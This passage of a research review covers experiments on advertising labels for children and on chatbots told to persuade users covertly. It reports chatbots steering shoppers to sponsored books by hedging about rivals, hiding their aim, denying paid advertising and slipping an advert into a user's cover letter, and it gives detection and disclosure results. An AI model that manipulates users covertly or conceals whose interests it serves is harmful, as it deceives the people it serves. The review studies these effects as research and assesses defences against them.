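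De Pauw (2018), in *Children's Advertising Literacy*, found a similar split with a sponsored YouTube video. In the video, a teenage vlogger attempts a tongue twister with her mouth full of a salty snack, shows the bag and says how much she likes it. Some of the 240 children, mostly aged 10 to 12, first saw De Jans and colleagues' yellow-on-black label for six seconds. Among children who had not had an advertising lesson beforehand, the label did not improve understanding. It did make the vlogger seem less believable and lowered children's opinion of the snack brand, but their reduced trust in her explained only part of that drop.

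De Pauw assigned whole classes to the conditions, two to each, so this evidence is weaker than if the same number of children had been assigned individually. One class in an unusually bad mood could have produced some of the difference. Still, together with the advergame results, the evidence suggests that a label can make children like a brand less without helping them understand persuasion.

### When a label helps the sponsor

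Critics argue that labels may make sponsored messages more effective, for example by drawing attention to the product or making the sponsor look honest. There is some evidence for both.

*What Is Influencer Marketing and How Does It Target Children* (2019), a review by De Veirman, Hudders and Nelson, describes a trial in which 151 children aged 9 to 11 watched popular YouTubers promote either an unhealthy snack or something other than food, with or without a label. Children who saw the labelled snack promotion then ate 41 percent more of the snack than those who saw no food promotion, while those who saw the snack promotion without a label did not eat significantly more.

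This trial matters because it measured what children ate, whereas the other experiments asked what they liked or wanted. But it does not establish that the label caused the extra eating, because one group can differ significantly from a control group while another just misses significance, even if the two hardly differ from each other. The label may simply have drawn the children's attention to the snack.

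A study of product placement for ketchup found something similar. The European Union prohibits product placement in children's programmes, but *Disclosing Brand Placement to Young Children* points out that children can still encounter it in many other places. De Pauw showed 98 Belgian children aged 8 to 10 a cooking programme that repeatedly featured a well-known ketchup. Some first saw a red warning triangle with a message saying the programme contained advertising, some first heard the same message after an alarm sound, and the rest had no warning. Children who saw the triangle understood the advertising better than unwarned children, scoring 2.18 out of 4 against 1.26, but they also liked the ketchup more, rating it 3.97 out of 5 against 3.23. The spoken warning improved understanding somewhat less and made no significant difference to liking.

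The rise in liking only just reached significance (p = 0.042), and better understanding did not explain it. In a second experiment, 142 children watched a film excerpt featuring a popular brand of sweets, with the warning shown either before the excerpt or throughout it. As with the YouTube videos, children understood better when the warning came first. Those who understood better also had a slightly higher opinion of the brand, but only if they saw nothing wrong with brands appearing in films.

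Labels can also advertise the brand. In the fish-stick experiment, about 79 percent of the children who saw the label could later name the brand, compared with 56 percent of those who didn't. The label contained the brand's name, so the sponsor got ten extra seconds of exposure on an otherwise empty screen. Regulators could avoid some of this exposure by requiring a plain statement that the video contains advertising, but then viewers wouldn't learn who had paid.

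De Pauw's experiment with the vlogger gives some support to the idea that disclosure makes a sponsor look honest. The label made her seem less believable but also more open about the advertising. Distrust lowered children's opinion of the advertisement by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and perceived openness raised it by the same amount, so the two effects cancelled out. But children who thought the vlogger had been open about the sponsorship liked the brand slightly less.

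Adults' reactions to a disclosure depend largely on whether they think the advertising practice is fair. De Pauw describes a study by Wei, Fischer and Main (2008) in which people learned that a brand had paid for a mention in a radio show. Those who considered this unfair thought less of the brand, while those who considered it fair and already knew the brand well thought more of it. Yoo (2009) found that a disclosure about paid search results made people less likely to click on them, mainly if they disapproved of the practice.

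These cases seem to be exceptions, since Eisend and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that disclosure lowered adults' opinion of the brand on average. Labels are most likely to help a sponsor when the audience already likes the brand or the presenter and sees nothing wrong with paid promotion. Advertisers can choose presenters who have such audiences.

Another version of the objection is that once sponsors have disclosed the payment, they may feel free to push harder and blame viewers for not heeding the label. These experiments can't test that, because the researchers varied only the label and kept the sponsored message the same. To test it, researchers would have to let sponsors or influencers write their own messages, require only half of them to use a label, and compare what the two groups wrote.

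## Experiments on whether people notice persuasion by chatbots

Salvi and colleagues tested whether people notice when a chatbot's advice favours a sponsor. They gave chatbots books to promote and asked users afterwards what they had seen.

The 2,012 participants were American adults who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and expected to receive it. A random draw designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and someone unaffected by promotion would choose one about 20 percent of the time.

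The researchers compared five ways of presenting the books, in two studies run in January and February 2026:

- A search engine put the sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
- A chatbot put the sponsored book first in each set of five but described all five neutrally.
- A chatbot had instructions to persuade users to choose sponsored books.
- A chatbot had the same instructions, but users got a warning that it would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
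- A chatbot had instructions to persuade users without letting them notice.

Each chatbot user talked to one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b). The share of users who chose sponsored books did not differ significantly between models.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
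|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change how many people chose sponsored books, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did. About 27% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only listed those books first, compared with about 61% when it tried to persuade them. Persuasion therefore changed the choice of nearly half the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book.

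The transcripts suggest how the persuading chatbot influenced users' choices. It used superlatives and emotional language almost exclusively for sponsored books, and it often told users that a sponsored book suited their tastes. It seldom invented facts. It also added caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly, giving users no reason to want them.

Making the alternatives sound worse was the tactic most closely linked to users' choices. Other things being equal, a conversation in which the chatbot hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one in which it treated both alike. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to personal taste. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics during each conversation, and easily persuaded users may have prompted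 more of them.

If the link is causal, it helps explain why so few people noticed. People are used to salespeople gushing, but a lukewarm remark about a rival book sounds candid.

### Noticing and identifying

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who had reported no bias scored zero. Salvi and colleagues call the average of these scores "detection accuracy".

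For the persuading chatbot, detection accuracy was 17.9 percent, which combines two steps:

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

About 22 percent of users reported bias, and on average 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. Detection accuracy would have risen to only 22.3 percent if those users had named only sponsored books, but to 80.1 percent if every user had reported bias and named books as accurately as they did. Users' main failure was not noticing the bias, since those who did notice it could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

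Some people who report bias haven't spotted any. Among search users, 11.7 percent reported bias, but only 24.4 percent of the books they named were sponsored, compared with the 20 percent expected if they had named books at random. The guessing formula from the picture tests of children can correct for lucky guesses. With *p* = 0.801 (the sponsored share of the books named) and *g* = 0.2 (the share expected by chance), it implies that about three-quarters of the persuading chatbot's users who reported bias, or 17 percent of all its users, knew which books it favoured.

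The question about bias may also have missed people who noticed the chatbot favouring some books but did not consider it biased. Everyone in the labelled condition received a warning and saw labels, yet only 39.9 percent reported bias. Many of the others probably saw that some books were sponsored and still thought the advice was fair. Without labels, too, some users may have noticed the chatbot's enthusiasm and taken it for an honest opinion. So the 22.3 percent better reflects how many people thought the chatbot was steering them than how many saw it favour a book.

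Noticing bias didn't reliably prevent people from choosing sponsored books. The warning and labels nearly doubled the share who reported bias, while the share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points. The margin of error ranges from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the notices may have helped somewhat or not at all. The comparison is also weaker because the labelled group took part about three weeks after the unlabelled one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that plainly stating the chatbot's persuasive aim did reduce persuasion. A "Sponsored" label may be less effective because it discloses only a payment, and users have to infer that the chatbot is trying to persuade them.

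### What hiding the aim cost

The chatbot instructed to hide its aim was much harder to detect, but also much less persuasive. Compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the openly persuasive chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. The one that hid its aim raised it by 14 points, about 60 percent less.

The concealment worked because the chatbot dropped much of what had made it effective. It appealed to users' personal tastes about half as often and largely stopped describing unsponsored books flatly, though it still added caveats to them fairly often.

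Salvi and colleagues consider this combination of influence and near-invisibility the most worrying for misuse. But a sponsor interested only in sales would do better without concealment. Of every 100 users of the openly persuading chatbot, at least 39 chose a sponsored book and didn't report bias (61.2 − 22.3). With the concealed one, the number can't be more than 41, since only 41 chose a sponsored book at all. Hiding the aim makes commercial sense only if users who notice persuasion shop elsewhere.

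### What people did after learning the truth

Before learning about the sponsorship, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues think this suggests the chatbots had really convinced people, since participants steered into choices they didn't want should have readily taken the dollar.

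Another explanation is that many participants may not have cared much which book they got, and people without strong preferences are easy to steer. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet nearly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book.

The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone choose again. Across all conditions, 97 people switched from the book to the dollar and 17 switched the other way. With the persuading chatbot, the share of people keeping their book fell by 5.2 points. Of the roughly 152 people in that group who had first kept their book, 26, or one in six, gave it up, compared with one in thirteen in the search group.

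The share also fell by 5.0 points in the group that had seen the warning and labels. They already knew that the chatbot would promote some books, so the full explanation must have changed how they saw the conversation. Satisfaction ratings had not revealed a problem. Users of the persuading chatbot had rated their experience higher than search users did, and were about as confident that they had chosen a suitable book.

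Low stakes may explain some of the 61.2 percent. Participants earned $2 for one session of about 11 minutes, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone spending their own money on a laptop would probably read reviews on another site, which can help them resist persuasion even if they don't notice it. But a real advertiser would match products to users instead of choosing them at random, which could make persuasion stronger.

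### Brands that people saw but did not take for advertising

People can also notice a product in a chatbot's answer and explain it away. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), published in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that guessed a user's interests and personality from the conversation and worked a matching product into its answers. The 179 participants, all adults in the United States, thought they were helping to assess the chatbot's personality. The instructions allowed about 11 minutes for everyday tasks, such as planning meals, writing a story or drafting a cover letter, and a short period of free use. One group got no advertisements, one got unlabelled advertisements, and one got advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Half of each group used GPT-3.5 and half used GPT-4o, both now old models.

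Between 67 and 88 percent of the people shown advertisements, depending on the group, noticed products or brands in the answers. Fewer recognized them as advertising. One person who had noticed Coursera and LinkedIn assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were "popular and trustable sources". Others mistook the advertisers' links for references and therefore found the answers more credible. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it.

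This shows, as the e-book experiment could not, that a user may see the brand, briefly wonder why it is there, and settle on an innocent explanation. That explanation is often reasonable, because chatbots do mention well-known companies without payment. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), Tang and Shin, two of the researchers, advise users to be more suspicious of new or little-known brands. The advice is sensible, but it leaves users least suspicious of the largest advertisers.

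About 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the advertising, far more than clicked on the link. Asking didn't always help, and one participant reported that the chatbot denied being paid to advertise. Another, apparently a teacher, found that the chatbot had added a line to a cover letter saying the applicant used Canva, a design service, to make classroom materials. If the teacher had sent the letter, the employer would have read the advertisement as the teacher's own words.

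In a study by Tang and colleagues, participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful when its responses contained unlabelled advertisements than when they contained none. These differences are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. The researchers also relied largely on what people said had influenced them, which is a poor guide when the influence is meant to go unnoticed.

People's beliefs about chatbots affect how they explain a chatbot's behaviour. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that persuasion experiments seldom measure these beliefs, including beliefs about whose interests a chatbot serves. They examined transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they thought the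 chatbot was gullible, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Someone who distrusted the hotel chatbot's judgement in this way might double-check its facts without wondering who had paid for them.

### Eight weeks of covert political argument

All these experiments lasted one session. Research on AI persuasion in everyday settings is scarce, and some of it concerns ordinary advertising slots. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, for instance, Amieur, Roussillon and Goga ran AI-written advertisements in real campaigns on Meta's platforms, where users don't have to pick the advertisement out of a conversation.

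The best evidence on prolonged use comes from politics, and it is much less alarming. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot platform the researchers had built. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their position.

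Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The margin of error for the covert effect is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so this measure alone can't rule out zero effect. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36.

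The chatbot brought up basic income, the subject of its covert argument, in about 3.4 percent of conversations. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third had encountered the argument. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the platform, but 40 percent of participants still never encountered the argument.

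The covert argument also had little effect on people who received it because of the hidden instructions, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

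Users did notice something. On a five-point scale, those assigned to receive the covert argument rated the platform 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them than the control group did. Some of them never encountered the argument, and if those people noticed nothing, the rise among the rest was about 0.2 points. Participants also became slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it, which suggests that steering users would hurt a company somewhat. However, they didn't send significantly fewer messages during the eight weeks. They also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

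In the open conversation, recognizing the chatbot's aim did little to protect the adults who took part, many of whom changed their minds. They rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than other participants rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. It shifted their views about ten times as much as the covert chatbot had shifted the first group's. Its arguments were also longer and more focused, so being open about its aim may not have made it more persuasive.

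### Why shopping and politics may differ

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect on political views. The 14-point gain of the covert bookselling chatbot over a neutral one is evidence that this doesn't hold for shopping.

Political opinions are not especially hard for AI to shift. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The 21-point shift on basic income also suggests this.

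Much of the contrast probably comes from how often the chatbots had a chance to persuade. Every participant in the e-book experiment had come to choose a book, so every recommendation was a chance to persuade, whereas people using a chatbot for their own purposes seldom mention public policy. In another test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it either favourably or evenly. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The topics differ, but the result fits the idea that steering works best on a subject the user is already discussing.

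The bookseller also controlled what users knew about the alternatives. It could dampen interest in four unfamiliar books with a few bland sentences, and participants had agreed not to look elsewhere. A chatbot discussing a policy has less control, because a voter has usually heard something about it from other people. The bookseller didn't have to change an existing opinion either. If two novels appeal to a reader equally, a slight push is enough to decide between them, while the same push might be too small to measure on a scale of political opinion.

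Timing may also matter. Participants picked a book while the praise was still on the screen, but many of those asked about basic income gave their final opinion days or weeks after the chatbot had last mentioned it. Among those whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to bring it up in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the subgroup after seeing the data, and people who talk about the economy just before a survey may be unusual.

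In the experiment, the covert argument worked about as well on people with strong opinions about basic income as on people with weak ones. This gives little support to another possible explanation, that people defend political views they already hold but have no position on an unknown novel.

The style of persuasion seems to differ too. Political chatbots persuade best when they make many factual claims, as in the contest with the debaters. But a study described in the London School of Economics news item *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* found that their arguments tended to become less accurate as they did so. The bookselling chatbots used less analytical language for sponsored books than for the others. Readers can fairly easily recognize that a political chatbot making dozens of claims is arguing, but a warm description of a novel is less obviously persuasion because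 it is what they asked for.

The important distinction may therefore be between requested advice and unrequested arguments. Someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for is in much the same position as the book buyers. This is still rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which such requests made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

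### Children and teenagers

Hardly anyone seems to have tested whether children or teenagers notice when a chatbot or voice assistant is trying to persuade them. This gap is odd, because researchers have studied children and commercials for fifty years and campaigners already treat marketing by AI as a problem. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, is about the use of commercial AI to sell to children and teenagers in California.

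The closest experiments do not test whether people notice persuasion. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a social robot argued for an incorrect solution to a mathematical problem, and the researchers examined which factors were associated with students' resistance. A student who knows the mathematics can resist without knowing why the robot is arguing. The study also sought to minimize influences such as liking, authority and scarcity, which advertisers rely on heavily.

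Other researchers have studied trust. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* compares how children judge explanations from voice assistants, teachers and other children. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, in *The Minds That Matter*, look at how a robot's mental capacities affect whether children trust it. Trust can affect how readily a child accepts a recommendation. But a child can have good reason to rely on a voice assistant for facts about volcanoes and still not know that it might favour one brand of trainers.

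Fu's experiments suggest that children would do badly at noticing persuasion by a chatbot. Children under 12 missed most of the advertisements in search results, even though each had its own place on the page. A chatbot's answer offers fewer clues, and more than three-quarters of the adults who used the bookselling chatbot that tried to persuade them reported no bias. The tasks are too different to estimate the gap between children and adults. To measure it, researchers would have to give both groups the same test, as the Dutch survey did with television commercials. The e-book task would suit older children well, but it depends on deceiving participants until the end. The adults had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, and an ethics board would be much more reluctant to accept such consent from a ten-year-old.

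## Experiments on telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

Regulators have so far favoured identity disclosures, which tell people that a chatbot is an AI, over intent disclosures, which tell them what it is trying to do. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested both kinds of disclosure.

### Telling people that it is an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels that say who wrote an argument. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

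The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people told that an AI was the author, 94.6 percent believed it, but their support rose almost exactly as much as that of people told nothing. The difference was 0.11 points (95 percent confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96). The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

Many readers would not have known without the label that an AI wrote the message. Among those told nothing, only 31 percent thought an AI had written it, and 39 percent thought a person had. So people can learn that an argument comes from an AI and still give it the same weight. The word "expert" in the label may have helped the message keep its weight, since it suggests the AI is credible.

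In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found much the same in conversation. They had 955 people talk to GPT-4o, which argued against their belief in a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim. They told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" groups.

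The paper gives a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model in which neither the description nor the chatbot's conversational style mattered. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the rival model had six extra terms, for the description, the style and their combinations, and was penalised for each. Spread evenly, the evidence is about nine to one against each term. The comparison was also weakened because only 45 percent of people given the "expert" description clearly wrote about their partner as a human, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

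Whether people think content came from an AI does matter in some settings. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that their chatbot worked even though people saw it as an AI. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, beliefs in that study fell further among participants who thought they were talking to a human. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

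The largest effect comes from an early sales experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019). Purchases fell by more than 79 percent when a sales bot disclosed that it was an AI, according to *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026). Customers who had taken the bot for a person would have learned a lot from that notice, but someone who has just opened a chatbot app already knows they are talking to an AI.

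### One chatbot and three notices

Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared the two kinds of disclosure directly in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In late July 2026, days before the EU began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy proposals with a chatbot based on GPT-5.6-terra. The chatbot was instructed to win support for the proposal with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. Participants rated their proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to six rounds.

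The chatbot was the same for everyone, and it had no information about which notice the user had seen:

- One group saw no notice.
- A second group saw a card stating that their partner was an AI and not a person. It stayed up for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat repeated the message throughout.
- A third group saw the same card with an extra warning: "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, disclosed that it had orders not to mention this, and described its method. It also quoted the chatbot's instructions. The banners repeated that the chatbot was there to change the user's opinion.

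Support rose by 12.6 points with no notice, by 13.1 points with the AI label and by 6.3 points with the intent disclosure.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out every effect of the AI label big enough to matter. An ordinary significance test checks only whether the data rule out an effect of zero. A small study may fail to do that even when the true effect is large, so a non-significant result wouldn't establish that the label did nothing. Before the experiment, they set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction. They then had to reject two hypotheses, that the label reduced persuasion by at least 3.7 points and that it increased persuasion by at least 3.7 points. To reject both, the 90 percent confidence interval has to fit entirely between −3.7 and 3.7. After adjusting for people's starting views, the estimated effect was 0.06 points,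 with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so both hypotheses were rejected.

This conclusion depends on the limit chosen, and 3.7 points is a generous one because it is nearly 30 percent of the chatbot's effect. But the interval would also have fitted within limits of 2.1 points, so the label removed at most about a sixth of the persuasion.

People noticed the label, since 97.8 percent of those who saw it recalled it. But they already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, 98 to 99 percent said so afterwards, and almost 30 percent of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Something similar may have happened with the Dutch children whom Olec told that commercials are meant to make them buy things, since most of them already knew that.

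Compared with the AI label alone, the intent disclosure cut persuasion by 6.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw it were more aware that their partner had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and reported arguing back more in their heads. Consistent with this, about 15.5 percent of them used a phrase such as "not convinced" in their messages at least once, compared with 7.1 percent of people who saw no notice. They did not become significantly angrier, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer.

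This is roughly how Roedder's cued processors behave, since they have the knowledge and use it when something prompts them. The experiment supports but doesn't prove that reading, because participants answered the questions about arguing back after giving their final opinion. Some may have noticed that they hadn't changed their minds and inferred that they must have resisted.

### What the experiment leaves open

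The intent disclosure told people the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to conceal the aim, and nobody knows how much each part contributed to the effect. The instructions to conceal may account for much of it, because people have reason to distrust a chatbot that hides its purpose, whatever that purpose is. People who saw the disclosure did feel slightly more deceived. If a campaign had to publish its chatbot's instructions, it could delete the ones about concealment, and the disclosure might then protect people less.

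The researchers also told all three groups that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", a hint that most chatbot users don't get. Even without a notice, participants scored about 4.6 out of 7 for awareness of persuasion. A disclosure might therefore have a larger effect in a hotel search, where users have less reason to suspect persuasion. But the effect might be smaller if people who came for help with a booking don't connect the notice with the advice.

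Participants saw the disclosure in a single session, on a card they couldn't skip, yet 21 percent of the people shown the intent disclosure failed to recall it correctly. If the disclosure worked only on those who recalled it, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points. People who saw the same banner every day might stop reading it. Unlike the participants, real users could also ignore the campaign or leave after the first message, so a disclosure might protect some people by leading them to end the conversation.

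Some of the 6.8 points may reflect what people were willing to admit. Once they had read that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion, moving the slider meant admitting that it had succeeded. The experiment had no behavioural measure that could show whether opinions had moved more than people reported.

The chatbot still had half its effect when people were told its aim, but that doesn't necessarily mean the disclosure failed to protect them. The chatbot argued from evidence, and a relevant fact is still relevant when it comes from a campaigner. Ideally, people who know the aim would discount the weak claims and keep the strong ones. We can't tell from a smaller average shift whether they did that or discounted everything.

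In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful. Some participants first read that its training data favoured the opposing party's sources. The strongest version of this warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced ChatGPT's correction of their beliefs by 28 percent.

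Like the British participants, people who got the strongest warning wrote more argumentative messages. But here the warning made people more resistant to a truthful correction, so a notice that raises suspicion doesn't by itself help people identify which claims deserve it. Among those who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief, 34.4 percent fully reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1 percent with the strongest one.

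### Pointing out persuasion as it happens

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Kynnedy Smith and colleagues tried to make disclosure more specific by attaching it to individual replies. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. About half the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a reply to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

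People without these notices moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and people with them moved 3.3 points. They also lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 out of 7. The notices had less effect on whether people planned to follow its advice (0.52 standard deviations) than on whether they thought it ethical (0.85).

Only 4.6 percent of messages from participants who got the notices confronted the chatbot about its motives, for example "it feels like you are steering me to only that option". About 28 percent disputed the substance of what the chatbot had written, and 40.5 percent showed no resistance. These figures include messages that people sent before the first notice appeared. People can evidently resist by asking ordinary questions about the advice, without making an accusation.

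The result is encouraging, but the notices drew on a plan that the system would lack outside the laboratory. The chatbot chose its tactic and incentive before writing each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. For now, notices this specific would need the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot, who has a reason to withhold it. The interface also gave advice, including a note on what a healthier assistant would have done, so the 12-point difference isn't purely an effect of disclosure.

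Vaguer warnings have had much less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as justified. A banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Two other banners warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one of these added that this could harm relationships and well-being. Both reduced trust in the chatbot slightly, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

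The warnings may still have helped slightly, though any benefit was much smaller than the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to conclude that a label had no meaningful effect only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's sense of being right, the intervals for the two explicit warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20.

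The results may differ because "may agree with you" describes a habit of the chatbot, while the British notice named a goal and the exact position the chatbot would push. People may also have little reason to resist flattery, since the chatbot was telling them what they hoped to hear. No study has directly tested either explanation.

### Why the sponsorship notice did so little

In the e-book experiment, the warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points. The reduction was not statistically significant, which seems to contradict the British result. To compare the two, it helps to express each reduction as a share of the chatbot's persuasive effect. The persuading chatbot had raised the share by 34.4 percentage points over one that merely listed sponsored books first. The notices removed

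5.7 / 34.4 ≈ 17 percent

of that. The British intent disclosure removed

6.8 / 12.6 ≈ 54 percent.

Chance probably accounts for some of the gap. Salvi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.47 for the sponsorship notices, but they corrected it for comparing all five of their conditions with one another. The standard errors of the shares without and with the notices, 2.4 and 2.5 points, combine to about 3.5 points. Taken on its own, the comparison has a p-value of about 0.10 and a 95 percent confidence interval from a 12.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise, so the notices may well have helped a little.

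The notices almost certainly did not halve persuasion. That would have required a fall of about 17 points, and even the wider interval that allows for multiple comparisons extends only to a fall of 15. Salvi and colleagues had planned their samples to detect a difference of about 10 points, so they would probably have detected a halving. However, the group with the notices took part later than the group without them, so a difference between the participants may have hidden part of the benefit.

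| Experiment | What the notice disclosed | Outcome | Share of persuasion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label | The speaker is an AI | Opinion of a policy | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, intent disclosure | Aim, position, method and orders to conceal | Opinion of a policy | 54% |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Tactics and hidden incentives, reply by reply | Belief about the topic discussed | 78% |
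| DiGiuseppe and Robison, strongest warning | Bias towards the opposing party | Belief about economics | 28% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Some products are promoted, and which ones | Choice of a book | 17%, not significant |

The British disclosure explained that the whole conversation served one aim, while the "Sponsored" label marked particular books. Much of the persuasion seems to have come from how the chatbot described the other books. A shopper who discounted everything the chatbot said about a sponsored book would still have read that its rivals were slow or unremarkable, and nothing marked those remarks as part of the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without having tested it, that people noticed the label but did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments.

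The bookselling models could also respond to the label, and in the labelled condition they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality or relevance. The British chatbot couldn't do this because it had no information about what notice the user had seen. The bookselling models did this only occasionally, so it probably explains little of the difference.

The survey also measured opinions on a 100-point scale, where a notice that halves the chatbot's influence has a visible effect, while the bookshop experiment measured a choice between books, which might not change at all. Suppose a reader would rate one book 60 and a sponsored one 58, and the chatbot's praise adds ten points to the sponsored book. If a notice makes the reader discount half the praise, the sponsored book still leads by 63 to 60, and the reader still chooses it. Resisting also took more effort in the bookshop,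 where participants had to find another book, than in the survey, where they could leave a slider alone.

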